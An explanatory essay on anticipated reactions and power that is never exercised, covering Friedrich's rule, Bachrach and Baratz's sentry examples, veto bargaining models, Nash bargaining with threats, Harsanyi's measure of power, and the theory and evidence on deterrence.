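# Anticipated reactions and the effects of power that is never exercised

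## How power can work without being used

People often change what they do because of what somebody else could do to them. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction. One person avoids an act because they expect another to respond badly to it, and the other person need not act, threaten to act, or even notice. For example, a driver who sees a second car approaching a crossing fast from the side will usually brake, whoever has the right of way and whether or not the second driver has noticed them.

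In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling used a crossing like this to explain how threats work. A bulldozer can go first regardless of what anyone else wants. An ordinary car can only threaten damage, usually to both cars. Its driver has to hope that the other driver values his limbs, has seen the car coming, and has his own car under control, all of which have little to do with the size of the engine.

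An actor's capacity is what it can do to or for others, whether or not it ever does it. To exercise power is to use that capacity, for example by casting a veto, firing an employee or carrying out a punishment. A capacity can change what people do even when its holder does not use it, although exercise is the natural thing to study because it can be observed.

### Friedrich's rule

The name "anticipated reactions" goes back to Carl Joachim Friedrich's *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). Friedrich, a German-born political theorist at Harvard, found influence hard to define because it usually changes people's conduct without any outward sign. Parliament's influence on a ministry is as hard to see as a courtesan's influence on a king. In both cases, the minister or king works out beforehand how the other will react and adjusts, so an onlooker sees only consent.

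Friedrich's main example was the British Foreign Office. Somebody once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official, how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could name one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course. This suggested that public opinion hardly mattered, but Friedrich concluded nearly the opposite. Officials discussed almost every day how the public or Parliament would react to a move, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to back down.

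Friedrich also gave a grimmer example. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Grey, would not make clear whether Britain would fight beside France and Russia against Germany, because he believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain would. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others later called this hesitation a major cause of the war. Grey avoided provoking the Liberal revolt he feared, but if Friedrich has the history right, the prospect of it still shaped British policy at a critical time.

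Despite its name, Friedrich's rule does not mention anticipation. He worded it as a guide to finding influence. If an observer can trace the reversal of a decision to a particular person or group, that person or group probably has influence throughout the surrounding context. A single visible reversal is therefore evidence about many other decisions that were never reversed.

This is a bold inference. Crowe's one case is equally consistent with a Foreign Office that defers to public opinion every day and one that was troubled by it only once. Officials' daily talk about how the public would react is the evidence that decides between them, but the rule leaves out evidence of that kind. The political scientist Herbert Simon later treated this gap as a problem of measurement. Friedrich returned to the subject in *Man and His Government* (1963), where he devoted a chapter to influence and the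 rule.

Anticipation can also make observers mistake who is influencing whom. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagined a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority of lawmakers will find acceptable. Congress passes every one. An observer who counted victories would call this president very powerful, even though the perfect record comes from the president's deference to Congress.

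### Capacity, belief and exercise

In ordinary talk, "having power" can mean that a person has a capacity, that other people believe the person has it, that they believe the person would use it if the occasion arose (which strategists call credibility), or that the person does use it. Some of these can easily be true without the others.

Bachrach and Baratz explain power with an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt or be shot. Even if the gun is empty, the stranger will stop if he believes that it is loaded and that the sentry would fire. The sentry is then bluffing about his capacity to shoot, and the stranger stops only because of his beliefs. A sentry with a loaded gun and secret orders never to fire is also bluffing, but about his willingness. By contrast, a marksman hidden in a tower where no stranger would think to look can shoot intruders, but he deters nobody until people learn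 he is there.

The use of force can mean that power has failed. In Bachrach and Baratz's original article, a sentry orders strangers to halt at a gate. One of them, a saboteur who cares more about getting in than about his own life, runs at the gate and is killed. Bachrach and Baratz count this as force and as a failure of power, since the sentry wanted the man to stop. Schelling makes the same division, arguing that brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt succeeds best when it is held in reserve. Another stranger, a trained soldier, halts because he thinks that one ought to obey sentries, and he would have halted for an unarmed one. To an observer, he looks exactly like a man who halts out of fear, so compliance alone does not establish that someone acted on an anticipated reaction.

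People can act on false beliefs about power even when nobody is bluffing. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz describe "misanticipated reactions," in which someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, then finds out that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to punish anyone. For example, an employee may drop a plan because he wrongly expects his manager to dislike it. The manager has deceived nobody and cannot correct the mistake unless the employee mentions it.

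American officials took the point about belief seriously during the Cold War. A policy text from the period, archived by the American defense think tank NIPP (2024), describes deterrence as a set of beliefs in the minds of Soviet leaders about American capabilities and will. The same passage flatly denies that deterrence can be a bluff. Strictly, this does not follow, because a false belief deters for as long as it lasts. The denial makes better sense as practical advice, since an opponent with spies, and decades in which to use them, has many chances to discover a bluff.

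### The basic calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how these beliefs combine. An actor is thinking of doing something that another party would dislike. Let B be the gain from doing it, L the loss if the other party responds, and p the chance of a response as the actor sees it. The actor refrains when

p × L > B

and goes ahead when the expected loss, p × L, is smaller than the gain.

The other party will respond only if it is able to, is willing to, and finds out. So p is the believed chance that it can respond, times the believed chance that it would be willing to if it could, times the believed chance that it would find out if it were both able and willing. Multiplying unconditional chances would give the wrong p if they were correlated, as they would be if the employers who watch most closely were also the quickest to punish.

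Suppose an employee is thinking of doing some paid work on the side for a competitor. The work is worth 10 to her (the units do not matter) and losing her job would cost her 50. She puts the chance that her employer could legally dismiss her at 0.9, the chance that it would want to at 0.5, and the chance that it would find out at 0.6. Then

p = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

and the expected loss is 0.27 × 50 = 13.5. That is more than 10, so she turns the work down. Her employer has done nothing and knows nothing about it.

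Now the company lets its staff work from home, and she lowers her estimate of the chance of detection to 0.4. The chance of a response, p, falls to 0.18 and the expected loss to 9, so she takes the work. The employer is still just as able and willing to dismiss her, and dismissal would do her just as much harm. With these figures, the tipping point is a p of 0.2, which corresponds to a detection chance of about 0.44.

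Every factor in p is a belief. If her contract forbids dismissal on these grounds but she has not read it, the first sum still comes to 13.5 and she still refrains. If her employer has some power over her that she has never heard of, believed ability and expected loss are both zero until the employer uses it.

Bachrach and Baratz reached a similar list without the arithmetic. They argued that a sanction gives one party power over another only if the second party knows what the first wants, regards the sanction as a loss, would rather comply than suffer it, and believes the threat is serious. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A sentry has no power over a deaf man who does not hear his challenge. A president who threatens to campaign against a congressman has no power over him if the campaign would make the congressman more popular with voters at home; in the notation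 above, L is then negative. Black protesters who staged sit-ins in the American South cared more about the righteousness of their cause than about the risk of injury, so B outweighed the losses they faced. When Indians sat down on railroad tracks in defiance of the British, nobody doubted that the British could run them over, but the protesters correctly judged that they would not. Ability was close to 1 but willingness was close to 0, so the product was small.

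The formula has no symbol for the first of those conditions, because it assumes the actor knows which act would bring the response. Applying the formula also involves two unstated choices about what to count, and either can change the answer. If the employer would take the employee's side earnings as well as dismiss her, the forfeited 10 is added to L, which becomes 60. With detection at 0.4, the expected loss is then 10.8, more than the 10 she would earn, so she turns the work down after all.

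The employer's other choice is how to treat people who comply. Schelling insists that a threat works only together with an assurance, which may be unspoken, that compliance will avert the harm. Suppose the employer sometimes dismisses blameless people on suspicion, and the employee puts her own chance of that at 0.1. Only the difference between 0.27 and 0.1 now deters her. That difference times 50 is 8.5, so she takes the work even at the original level of detection. An employer who wants obedience therefore benefits from reassuring employees as well as threatening them, and loses some of its power by punishing at random.

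Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a lecture he gave in 1959, describes blackmail as a game. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the resistance or punish it. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so most threats are somewhat implausible, and the victim will seldom be nearly certain that the threatener would punish resistance. Ellsberg also held that the estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and he concluded that successful blackmail is an art.

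An article on nuclear deterrence published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) illustrates how subjective they can be. The Soviet Union had lost 25 to 30 million people in the Second World War. Some analysts inferred that its leaders would accept losses on that scale again to be rid of the United States, while others inferred from the same figure that far smaller losses would deter them. Arithmetic can't settle that kind of disagreement. The formula is more useful for showing the direction in which a change in belief shifts behavior than for predicting what a particular person will do, and some people, like the soldier at the gate, are not calculating at all.

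### Threats, silence and hopes of favor

Someone who makes a spoken threat tells the other party which act will bring which penalty. Schelling quotes Herodotus's account of the instructions the Persians gave their ambassadors to certain Ionian cities. The ambassadors were first to promise the cities that they would not be harmed if they abandoned their allies. If the cities refused, the ambassadors were to state exactly what would happen, including the enslavement of the citizens and the confiscation of their land.

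His example of silence is the American victory at Mexico City in 1847. The Americans gave the capital back in exchange for what they wanted from the war, without having to say what they could do to it. Silence worked because they had already bombarded Vera Cruz, and the Mexican government could infer the threat from that, so this is not a pure case of unused power.

Whether a threat works without being stated depends on how much the other side already believes it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes threats that are credible even when unstated from threats that somebody has to make credible, and suggests the national border as a rough dividing line. Any invader expects a country to defend its own territory. It is less obvious that the country would accept heavy losses to defend another's, so its government has to persuade people that it would.

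A threat is also an act that others can quote, resent, and hold the speaker to. When the weaker side silently anticipates a reaction, the stronger side does nothing and may not even welcome the effect. The Liberal public that Grey had in mind, for example, did not set out to keep the Germans uncertain.

People may obey in hope of a reward as well as from fear of a penalty. Bachrach and Baratz describe an ambitious young man who unhappily submits to every dictate of a rich uncle. They call this influence if he obeys because he admires rich men, and power if he obeys because he thinks his inheritance depends on it, since they count promised rewards as sanctions along with threatened penalties. They admit that the young man himself may be unable to tell which it is. (Their usage differs from that of Friedrich, who had treated influence as one form of power.) In the calculation, the inheritance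 he might forfeit is included in L, just as a fine would be.

A promised reward uses up the holder's resources when it works, because the promise has to be kept, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. Presidents who trade government jobs for votes in Congress have fewer jobs left to trade. A hope that nobody has encouraged doesn't commit the holder to anything, so an uncle with one estate can have five obedient nephews who each hope to inherit it.

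The ways unused power works differ mainly in which of these quantities they change. A veto or a good fallback option lowers B, the gain the other side can expect from pressing for more. Control of an agenda also lowers B, because a proposal that will never come to a vote is hardly worth making. Deterrence raises L, the loss, and the belief that the loss would really follow. Reputation makes the power holder seem more willing to act, and surveillance makes detection seem more likely.

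## How an unused veto or fallback option changes a bargain

A legislature that expects a veto can avoid it by writing a different bill. The veto then affects the law even though nobody uses it. Game theorists analyze cases like this by backward induction. They work out what the person making the last decision would do, then use the answer to work out the decision before it. A child who has to cut a cake and let her brother pick the first slice expects him to take the bigger piece if she cuts it unevenly, so she cuts it evenly and he never gets a bigger piece.

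### A veto that nobody casts

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed the standard model of vetoes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with local school budgets in mind. The political scientist Charles Cameron applied it to American presidents in his book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), and *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the main versions.

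In a simple model, a policy, such as the level of a tax, is a point on a line from 0 to 100. The existing policy is 40, the president's ideal is 50 and the legislature's is 90. Each side cares only about how far the final policy is from its ideal. The legislature makes one proposal, which the president can sign or veto, and a veto leaves the policy at 40.

The president's ideal policy is 50, and the existing policy is 10 points away from it, so he will sign any bill between 40 and 60. The legislature wants the highest number it can get, so it proposes 60, and he signs. If he had no veto, the legislature would have enacted 90, so the veto lowers the result by 30 points even though he never uses it.

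More generally, write q for the existing policy, p for the president's ideal and c for the legislature's. When q is below both ideals and p is below c, the legislature proposes

min{c, 2p − q}

which is its own ideal or the highest bill the president would sign, whichever is lower.

The president gains nothing over the existing policy, because 60 is as far from his preferred 50 as 40 is. His veto protects him from 90, but the legislature gets all the benefit of the change.

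The president would do better if the legislature believed that he would veto everything except 50. It would then propose 50, which it prefers to 40, and he would sign. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. But it depends on his being ready to veto bills he prefers to 40, such as one at 55. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts how the economist Reinhard Selten realized that Nash equilibria can contain irrational plans of this sort. His stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, allows only plans that the players would want to carry out at every step, including steps they never reach. Here it gives the same answer as backward induction, a bill at 60.

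### How much depends on the existing policy

Now suppose the existing policy is 20 and nothing else has changed. The president will sign anything from 20 to 80, so the legislature proposes 80. The veto now moves policy by only 10 points. The table gives the results for several starting points. Without a veto, the policy would be 90 in every case.

| Existing policy | Bills the president would sign | Policy with a veto | Points moved by the veto |
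|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 |

When the existing policy is 70, the legislature proposes nothing, because it wants a higher policy but any increase would be vetoed. An onlooker would see neither a bill nor a veto, although the threat of a veto is keeping policy 20 points below what the legislature wants.

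In Romer and Rosenthal's original setting, school officials who want the largest possible budget ask voters to approve it. If the voters refuse, spending falls back to a level set by law. Suppose the typical voter's ideal is 50. If a "no" vote would close the schools, she will accept anything up to 100 rather than get 0. She will accept only up to 70 if the officials may spend 30 without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal concluded, oddly, that voters can be better off when officials may impose some tax without their consent.

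They suggested testing this in Oregon, where each school district could levy a certain amount without a vote. The amount was calculated from a base related to the district's spending in 1916 and raised by 6% a year. The bases varied widely, for reasons that had little to do with current needs. If the model is right, officials in districts with small bases should have been able to get larger budgets approved, other things being equal.

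A president can sometimes change existing policy by instructing a government agency, then use the veto to protect the change. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* gives the example of waterboarding, which the CIA had used on terrorism suspects at the president's direction. Congress passed a bill to forbid it in 2008, but George W. Bush vetoed the bill and Congress failed to override him, so the practice remained available. In the model, a president who can shift policy to 50 before the legislature acts gets exactly what he wants.

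Overrides weaken the veto. In the United States, two thirds of each chamber can enact a bill over the president's objection. Suppose the existing policy is again 40 and the member whose vote would decide an override has an ideal of 60. She prefers any policy between 40 and 80 to the existing one. The legislature can therefore propose 80, and the president may as well sign, because he can't stop it.

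Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that a president can't get more by vetoing the first offer and waiting for another, as long as everyone knows everyone's preferences. The president would accept 60 in the last round, so vetoing an earlier offer of 60 gains him nothing.

A voting body may be easier to exploit than a single president with a veto. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to the results of earlier votes. In many settings, including the division of money, she gets her favorite outcome regardless of the initial policy, even though the voters look ahead. The likely reason is that she can seek a different majority at each vote, whereas a president would have to agree every time. A good fallback therefore protects a group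 of voters less than the one-vote model suggests.

### Why presidents still cast vetoes

In the basic model with full information, nobody ever casts a veto. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't judge how powerful the veto is from how often it is used. But presidents do cast vetoes, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

The legislature may not know what the president will accept. Suppose his ideal is either 50, in which case he will sign nothing above 60, or 70, in which case he will sign 90. The legislature can propose 60, which he will sign in either case, but that is 30 points from its ideal of 90. Or it can propose 90 and risk a veto, which would leave policy at 40, 50 points from its ideal. If π is the probability that the president's ideal is 50, proposing 90 leaves policy an average of 50π points from the legislature's ideal, so it is the better choice whenever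 π is below 0.6. If π is 0.5, for example, the legislature will propose 90 and face a veto half the time.

This gives a president whose ideal is 70 a reason to pretend that it is 50. He prefers the bill at 90 to the existing policy, but if he vetoes it and the legislature believes his ideal is 50, the next bill will be at 60. But the legislature may instead give up, leaving the existing policy in place. Signing leaves him 20 points from his ideal. A veto leaves him 10 points away if the legislature tries again and 30 if it gives up, so bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance of its giving up is below a half. The legislature must also believe him, and one that knows he has a reason to bluff will be slower to make concessions.

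A party in Congress that opposes the president sometimes passes a popular bill because it knows he will veto it and wants voters to see him do so. Cameron says the usual example is the family leave bill that George H. W. Bush vetoed. Gilmour, a political scientist at the College of William & Mary, tested whether vetoes were better explained by this strategy or by Congress misjudging what the president would accept. He checked whether people already regarded a veto as certain when Congress passed the bill, in which case Congress can hardly have been surprised. According to Cameron and McCarty, newspapers had predicted most of the vetoes, though not all, and Gilmour concluded that deliberate provocation was the more important cause.

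### What the record of vetoes shows

Cameron counts 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992, about 2% of the bills Congress passed. This average is misleading because most bills are minor. When different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, presidents vetoed as many as 20% of the most important bills. The total also includes many trivial vetoes. Harry Truman's vetoes of the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labor law, and of a bill for the relief of one boy's legal guardian each count as one.

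A veto often leads to a better offer for the president. Vetoes usually kill less important bills, but Congress frequently revises the most important ones and passes them again. According to a summary of Cameron's book on adambrown.info, 80% of repassed bills contained some concession. Cameron also compared votes on successive versions of a bill and found that the line dividing supporters from opponents commonly shifted toward the president's position. These concessions are hard to explain if Congress wanted only to provoke a veto, so misjudgment and haggling must account for some vetoes.

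Veto threats also often win concessions. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann 2000) traces the history of 443 bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of these, conceded something on 63 and gave in completely on 10. The presidents vetoed all 33 unchanged bills and 36 of the 63 with some concessions, and signed the rest.

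These proportions overstate how often presidents used the veto, because the sample included every veto of a bill of any importance but only some of the signed bills. Correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimated that, after getting only part of what they asked for, presidents signed 53% of the bills they had threatened to veto. Some of those presidents were probably bluffing, and others may have meant the threat but found the compromise good enough. We can't tell which, because nobody knows whether they would have signed the original bill. The study also left out bills that never passed, so it missed any threat that persuaded Congress to drop a bill.

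The basic model is less accurate in predicting the total number of vetoes. It implies that vetoes become more common as the president and Congress move apart politically, but Cameron reports that this distance explains the number of vetoes per Congress very poorly. The opposition's share of House seats explains it much better. When the opposition has a majority there, each additional percentage point of seats goes with about one more veto, though Cameron admits that nobody yet knows why.

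Counting vetoes and concessions leaves out the bills that Congress wrote differently from the start because the president could veto them. Cameron calls these changes "anticipation effects" and suspects that they matter more than the vetoes themselves. They are hard to measure because every American president has had the veto, so there is no president without it to compare against.

Some of the best evidence comes from budgets, where the model implies that a veto does more to hold spending down than to push it up. A president who wants to spend less than Congress can limit spending, as in the first example. But suppose the president wants 90, Congress wants 50 and the existing level is 40. Congress proposes 50, and the president signs because he prefers 50 to 40, so his veto gains him nothing. Cameron and McCarty describe a study of spending bills by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins,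 which found that the veto helped presidents who wanted cuts much more than those who wanted increases. It is hard to see why a veto that mattered only when used would produce this pattern.

### Splitting a gain when one side can do without the other

In the veto model, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. In many bargains, though, both sides make offers, and what each can expect depends on its fallback payoff, which is what it would get if the talks failed.

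Suppose that Anna and Ben can earn 100 by working together and have to agree on how to divide it. If they can't agree, Anna will earn 20 on her own and Ben will earn nothing. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, published in 1950, solved problems of this kind by listing conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

- It should not depend on the units in which we measure each person's payoff.
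- It should leave nothing to waste.
- It should stay the same if options that the parties would not have chosen disappear.
- It should treat people in identical positions alike.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the division that makes the product of their gains over their fallback payoffs as large as possible. If Anna's share is x, the product is

(x − 20) × (100 − x)

and it is largest when x is 60. Anna gets 60 and Ben gets 40. A quicker way to find this is to set aside the 20 that Anna could earn anyway and divide the remaining 80 equally. If a is Anna's fallback payoff and b is Ben's, her share is

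(100 + a − b) / 2

With no fallback, she would have received 50. Her option to work alone is worth 10 to her, although she never uses it. A firm that could invest elsewhere has a similar advantage when it bargains with a government.

Nash's first paper took the fallback payoffs as given. Rausser and Swinnen (2011), in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, point out that in politics the parties can often choose them, by deciding what they would do to each other if they failed to agree. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cover this choice. Each side first picks a threat, and the two then bargain knowing what would happen if both carried out their threats.

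Suppose Anna becomes able to impose a loss of 20 on Ben without losing anything herself, perhaps by withdrawing a reference she once wrote for him. Ben's fallback payoff falls from 0 to −20, so Anna's share rises to (100 + 20 + 20) / 2, or 70, and Ben gets 30. Ben is 10 worse off than he was before Anna gained this ability, even though she has not withdrawn the reference.

A threat gains Anna less if carrying it out would hurt her too. If she would lose 5 by withdrawing the reference, her share is 67.5. If she would lose 20, as much as Ben, her share is back to 60, and if she would lose more than that, she does better not to threaten at all. Her share depends on the difference between the two fallback payoffs, which she wants to widen and Ben wants to narrow. Their interests are therefore directly opposed when they choose threats, even though both gain from the eventual agreement.

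If Ben can also inflict a loss of 20 on Anna without losing anything himself, her fallback payoff falls to 0 and his stays at −20. The split returns to 60 and 40, the same as when neither could hurt the other, so someone who saw only the agreement could not tell whether both bargainers had threats or neither did.

### Harsanyi's measure of power

The economist John Harsanyi used this theory to measure power. Earlier writers had proposed measuring one person's power over another by how much it changes the other's behavior. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a full measure should also include what it costs the holder to acquire or use the power, and what it would cost the other person to refuse. He called this second cost the strength of the power.

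Suppose the employee who could earn 10 by working for a competitor is certain she would be penalized for it. One employer would dismiss her, which would cost her 50, and another would dock her pay by 12. She turns the work down in both cases, so the employers appear equally powerful if we measure only her behavior. They differ once we count the size of the penalty, because the threat of dismissal would also have stopped her from taking work worth 40, while the threat of docked pay would not. If dismissing her would lose the employer a lot of business, the measure should include that cost too.

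Measuring power becomes harder when each side can put pressure on the other, as when the employee could resign in her employer's busiest month. Harsanyi developed a separate measure for these cases from bargaining theory, because a measure based on the outcome would miss threats that cancel out. If Anna and Ben can each inflict a loss of 20 on the other, each threat is worth 10 to the person who holds it, since anyone who gave theirs up would lose 10, but the two threats cancel out in the final split.

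### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The splits of 60–40 and 70–30 assume that payoffs are linear, meaning that each additional unit of money is worth as much to a person as the last. Most people are more cautious about risk than that implies. If Ben values money by its square root, so that his first few units matter far more to him than later ones, Nash's rule gives Anna about 73 and Ben about 27 without any threat. An observer who assumed linear payoffs would infer that Anna had some power over him. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) finds that the person who is more afraid of risk also settles for less in a model where both sides choose how tough to be and toughness risks a breakdown.

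The other big assumption is that both sides believe the threats. Harsanyi said at the 1994 seminar that players in cooperative games, the kind Nash was solving here, can make irrevocable threats. Real people often can't. Suppose withdrawing the reference would leave Anna worse off by 5. Once talks have failed, she would hurt both Ben and herself by doing it and gain nothing. If Ben reasons backward from that point, he will ignore the threat, and she will get 60 instead of 67.5, unless she has committed herself in advance or has a reputation to protect. If both think there is a 50% chance that she would carry out the threat, she gets 63.75. Abreu and Pearce (2015) found in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

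A president who vetoes a bill he dislikes doesn't have this difficulty, because he prefers the existing policy. Whether Anna's option of working alone strengthens her position depends on when she could take it. If she could earn her 20 only by leaving the talks for good, and Ben was going to offer her 50 anyway, he has no reason to fear that she will leave. The 60–40 split makes more sense if she earns the 20 while the talks continue, or if the talks might collapse for reasons that neither of them controls.

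Nash also assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Under those conditions, they always reach an agreement, just as the president in the basic model always signs. Experiments suggest that incomplete information is only one reason real bargains fail. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Backward induction implies that the second person should accept almost any offer. Cameron and McCarty report that proposers usually offer more than this reasoning requires, and that people sometimes reject low offers even though it costs them money. A president offered a bill at exactly 60 is in much the same position as the second person, so an unused veto may protect him better than the model implies.

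## How deterrence works and how it fails

To deter someone is to prevent an act by making its expected consequences worse for them than those of refraining. Ben could ignore Anna's threat to withdraw his reference because carrying it out would have hurt her. Governments that rely on deterrence often have the same problem as Anna. The worst consequence they can threaten is a major war, which would usually be terrible for their own people too.

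### What the target has to believe

*Deterrence* (Lebow and Stein 1990) lists what a defender must do. It must define the behavior it will not accept, announce that it will punish or restrain anyone who behaves that way, show that it is resolved to do so, and have the means. The last requirement is too strict, because a defender without the means can still deter people who believe it has them, as the sentry with the empty gun did.

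Deterrence also depends on the assurance that a target who complies will come to no harm. Suppose a landowner keeps a fierce dog to stop walkers from crossing a field. If the dog also bites walkers who keep to the path, they may as well cross the field.

### Making a costly response believable

The main difficulty is getting the target to expect the response. If a country threatens nuclear war over a small territory and then loses the territory, it must choose between accepting a small loss and starting a catastrophe. Everyone can see that it would prefer the small loss. Schelling thought the Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

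If the target expects the response, it makes little difference that the defender would suffer too. In Schelling's example, Western governments stayed out of Hungary during the Soviet intervention in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, to make Hungary not worth the risk. They did not have to believe that they would lose the war or suffer more from it than the Soviet Union. *Credible Commitments* sets out to disprove the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the side that carries it out. It describes three ways to gain credibility: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

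The classic way to reduce one's freedom is to burn a bridge. Suppose an army would lose 30 by retreating across a river and 100 by standing to fight. An enemy who knows these figures will advance, expecting the army to retreat. If the army burns the bridge behind it, it can only fight or be overrun and lose 150, so it will fight. The enemy now has to decide whether it wants a battle. The army gains from destroying its own best option as long as the enemy knows the bridge is gone and would rather not fight.

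Schelling finds the same idea in Xenophon, the Greek general and writer, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine to discourage an attack. More recently, the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island that the Communists might attack. He could hardly have evacuated them under fire, so the move committed him to fight if the island was attacked, and probably committed the United States to help him.

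Under the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", whoever was last able to avoid an accident is responsible for it. Schelling argues that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last chance to the other. A protester lying in front of a bulldozer leaves it to the driver if the driver can stop faster than the protester can get up.

A government can also sign treaties, station troops abroad and make public promises, so that backing down would do it serious political damage. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, separates this kind of commitment from costly signaling, though in practice the same speech can do both. A commitment changes what a government will want to do later, while a costly signal reveals what it already wants, because a government that was not prepared to fight would have been less willing to make the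 sacrifices the signal requires.

Governments have also claimed that their response would be automatic. In 1959, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on such threats, because a government that has to look responsible cannot also look impulsive forever. But he noted that President Kennedy tried something similar in 1962, when he declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This contradicted Kennedy's policy of proportionate response. Schelling still found the threat believable, partly because announcing it publicly must have made the response somewhat more likely.

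Automatic responses are easiest to believe when they are mild. Tank crews sent to control a riot can threaten to run people over or machine-gun them, but the rioters may doubt that they would do it. Schelling mentions a bumper that gives a slight electric shock to anyone who touches it. The shock requires no decision and is too mild for anyone to be ashamed of using it.

The remaining way to make a threat believable is to threaten a risk. Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980) to threats that leave something to chance. A government that would never choose a major war might still send ships to a place where one could start through accident or panic. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, the defender values the disputed territory at 10, and the challenger values it at 4. Nobody will believe that the defender would choose to lose 100 to save 10.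 But it might well take a step that carries a 5% chance of war, because its expected loss is only 5. The challenger's expected loss is also 5, which is more than the territory is worth to it, so it should back off.

The arithmetic makes this look safer than it is. If opponents do not back off, the defender has to run the risk, and after fourteen such crises the chance of at least one war would be slightly above one half. Governments also run some of this risk whether they want to or not. Schelling argued that even if Kennedy had promised a measured response in 1962, he could not have ruled out that a single nuclear explosion would lead to all-out war.

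### Why compliance has to be safe

The employee in the earlier example was less afraid of dismissal for working for a competitor once she thought her employer might dismiss her anyway. In general, let p be the chance that the target suffers the loss L if it goes ahead, and q the chance that it suffers the same loss if it complies. Then it refrains when

(p − q) × L > B

where B is again the gain from going ahead. If q is as large as p, no penalty is big enough to deter anyone. Schelling wrote that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim, "but it gives him no choice". For the same reason, he thought that a threat to kill a hundred million Soviet citizens would be useless against a Soviet attack if the United States meant to kill them afterward anyway.

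If the target thinks punishment is more likely when it complies (q) than when it defies (p), a harsher threat has the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a weapon that a stronger neighbor has forbidden. It puts the chance of invasion at 0.3 if it builds the weapon and 0.4 if it remains defenseless. If an invasion would mean a loss of 50, complying adds 5 to the government's expected losses compared with building the weapon. If the neighbor threatens a more destructive invasion, with a loss of 100, complying adds 10. The harsher threat makes the weapon more attractive, so the neighbor would do better to reduce q.

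That can be difficult, because the neighbor has to convince a suspicious government that there are things it will not do. The devices that make a threat believable can also make this assurance harder to believe. A dog running loose in a field deters walkers better than one its owner would have to release, but it is also more likely to get out and bite somebody on the path. Similarly, an automatic system that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 adds nothing to deterrence if false alarms raise q from 0 to 0.3.

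When Xenophon had to take a hill from an enemy, he left one side open so that the defenders could flee. According to a historian whom Schelling cites, the Mongols of Genghis Khan's early campaigns believed that the people they defeated could never become friends and had to die. Anyone who knew this had little reason to surrender.

### General and immediate deterrence

In a 1977 book, the political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished two situations that had both been called "deterrence". General deterrence keeps an adversary from seriously considering a challenge, because the balance of power makes the consequences obvious. Immediate deterrence is an attempt to stop a particular challenge that is already in prospect. The dog exerts general deterrence on the many walkers who never think of crossing the field. The owner's shout at a walker who already has a leg over the fence is immediate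 deterrence.

As Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) point out, a crisis means that general deterrence has already failed. When general deterrence succeeds, it leaves little to study, since nothing happens and there are no records of attacks that nobody considered. Researchers who wanted cases to count therefore turned to crises.

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled the best-known collection of cases and defended it in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (Huth and Russett, 1990). Their final list had 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to fight in the target's defense. They judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34 of them, almost 60%. Lebow and Stein reviewed most of the same cases, accepted only 10 as real examples of deterrence, and counted at most two of those as successes.

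The two teams used nearly the same definition but disagreed this much because they looked for different evidence. Huth and Russett coded what states did and said in public, such as moving troops or issuing warnings. Lebow and Stein wanted evidence that the challenger had seriously intended to attack and that the defender had seriously intended to fight, and they often could not find it. For example, they found no sign that the Soviet Union planned to invade Turkey when it put pressure on the country in 1946. Huth and Russett replied that British intelligence had recorded Soviet military movements consistent with a planned invasion.

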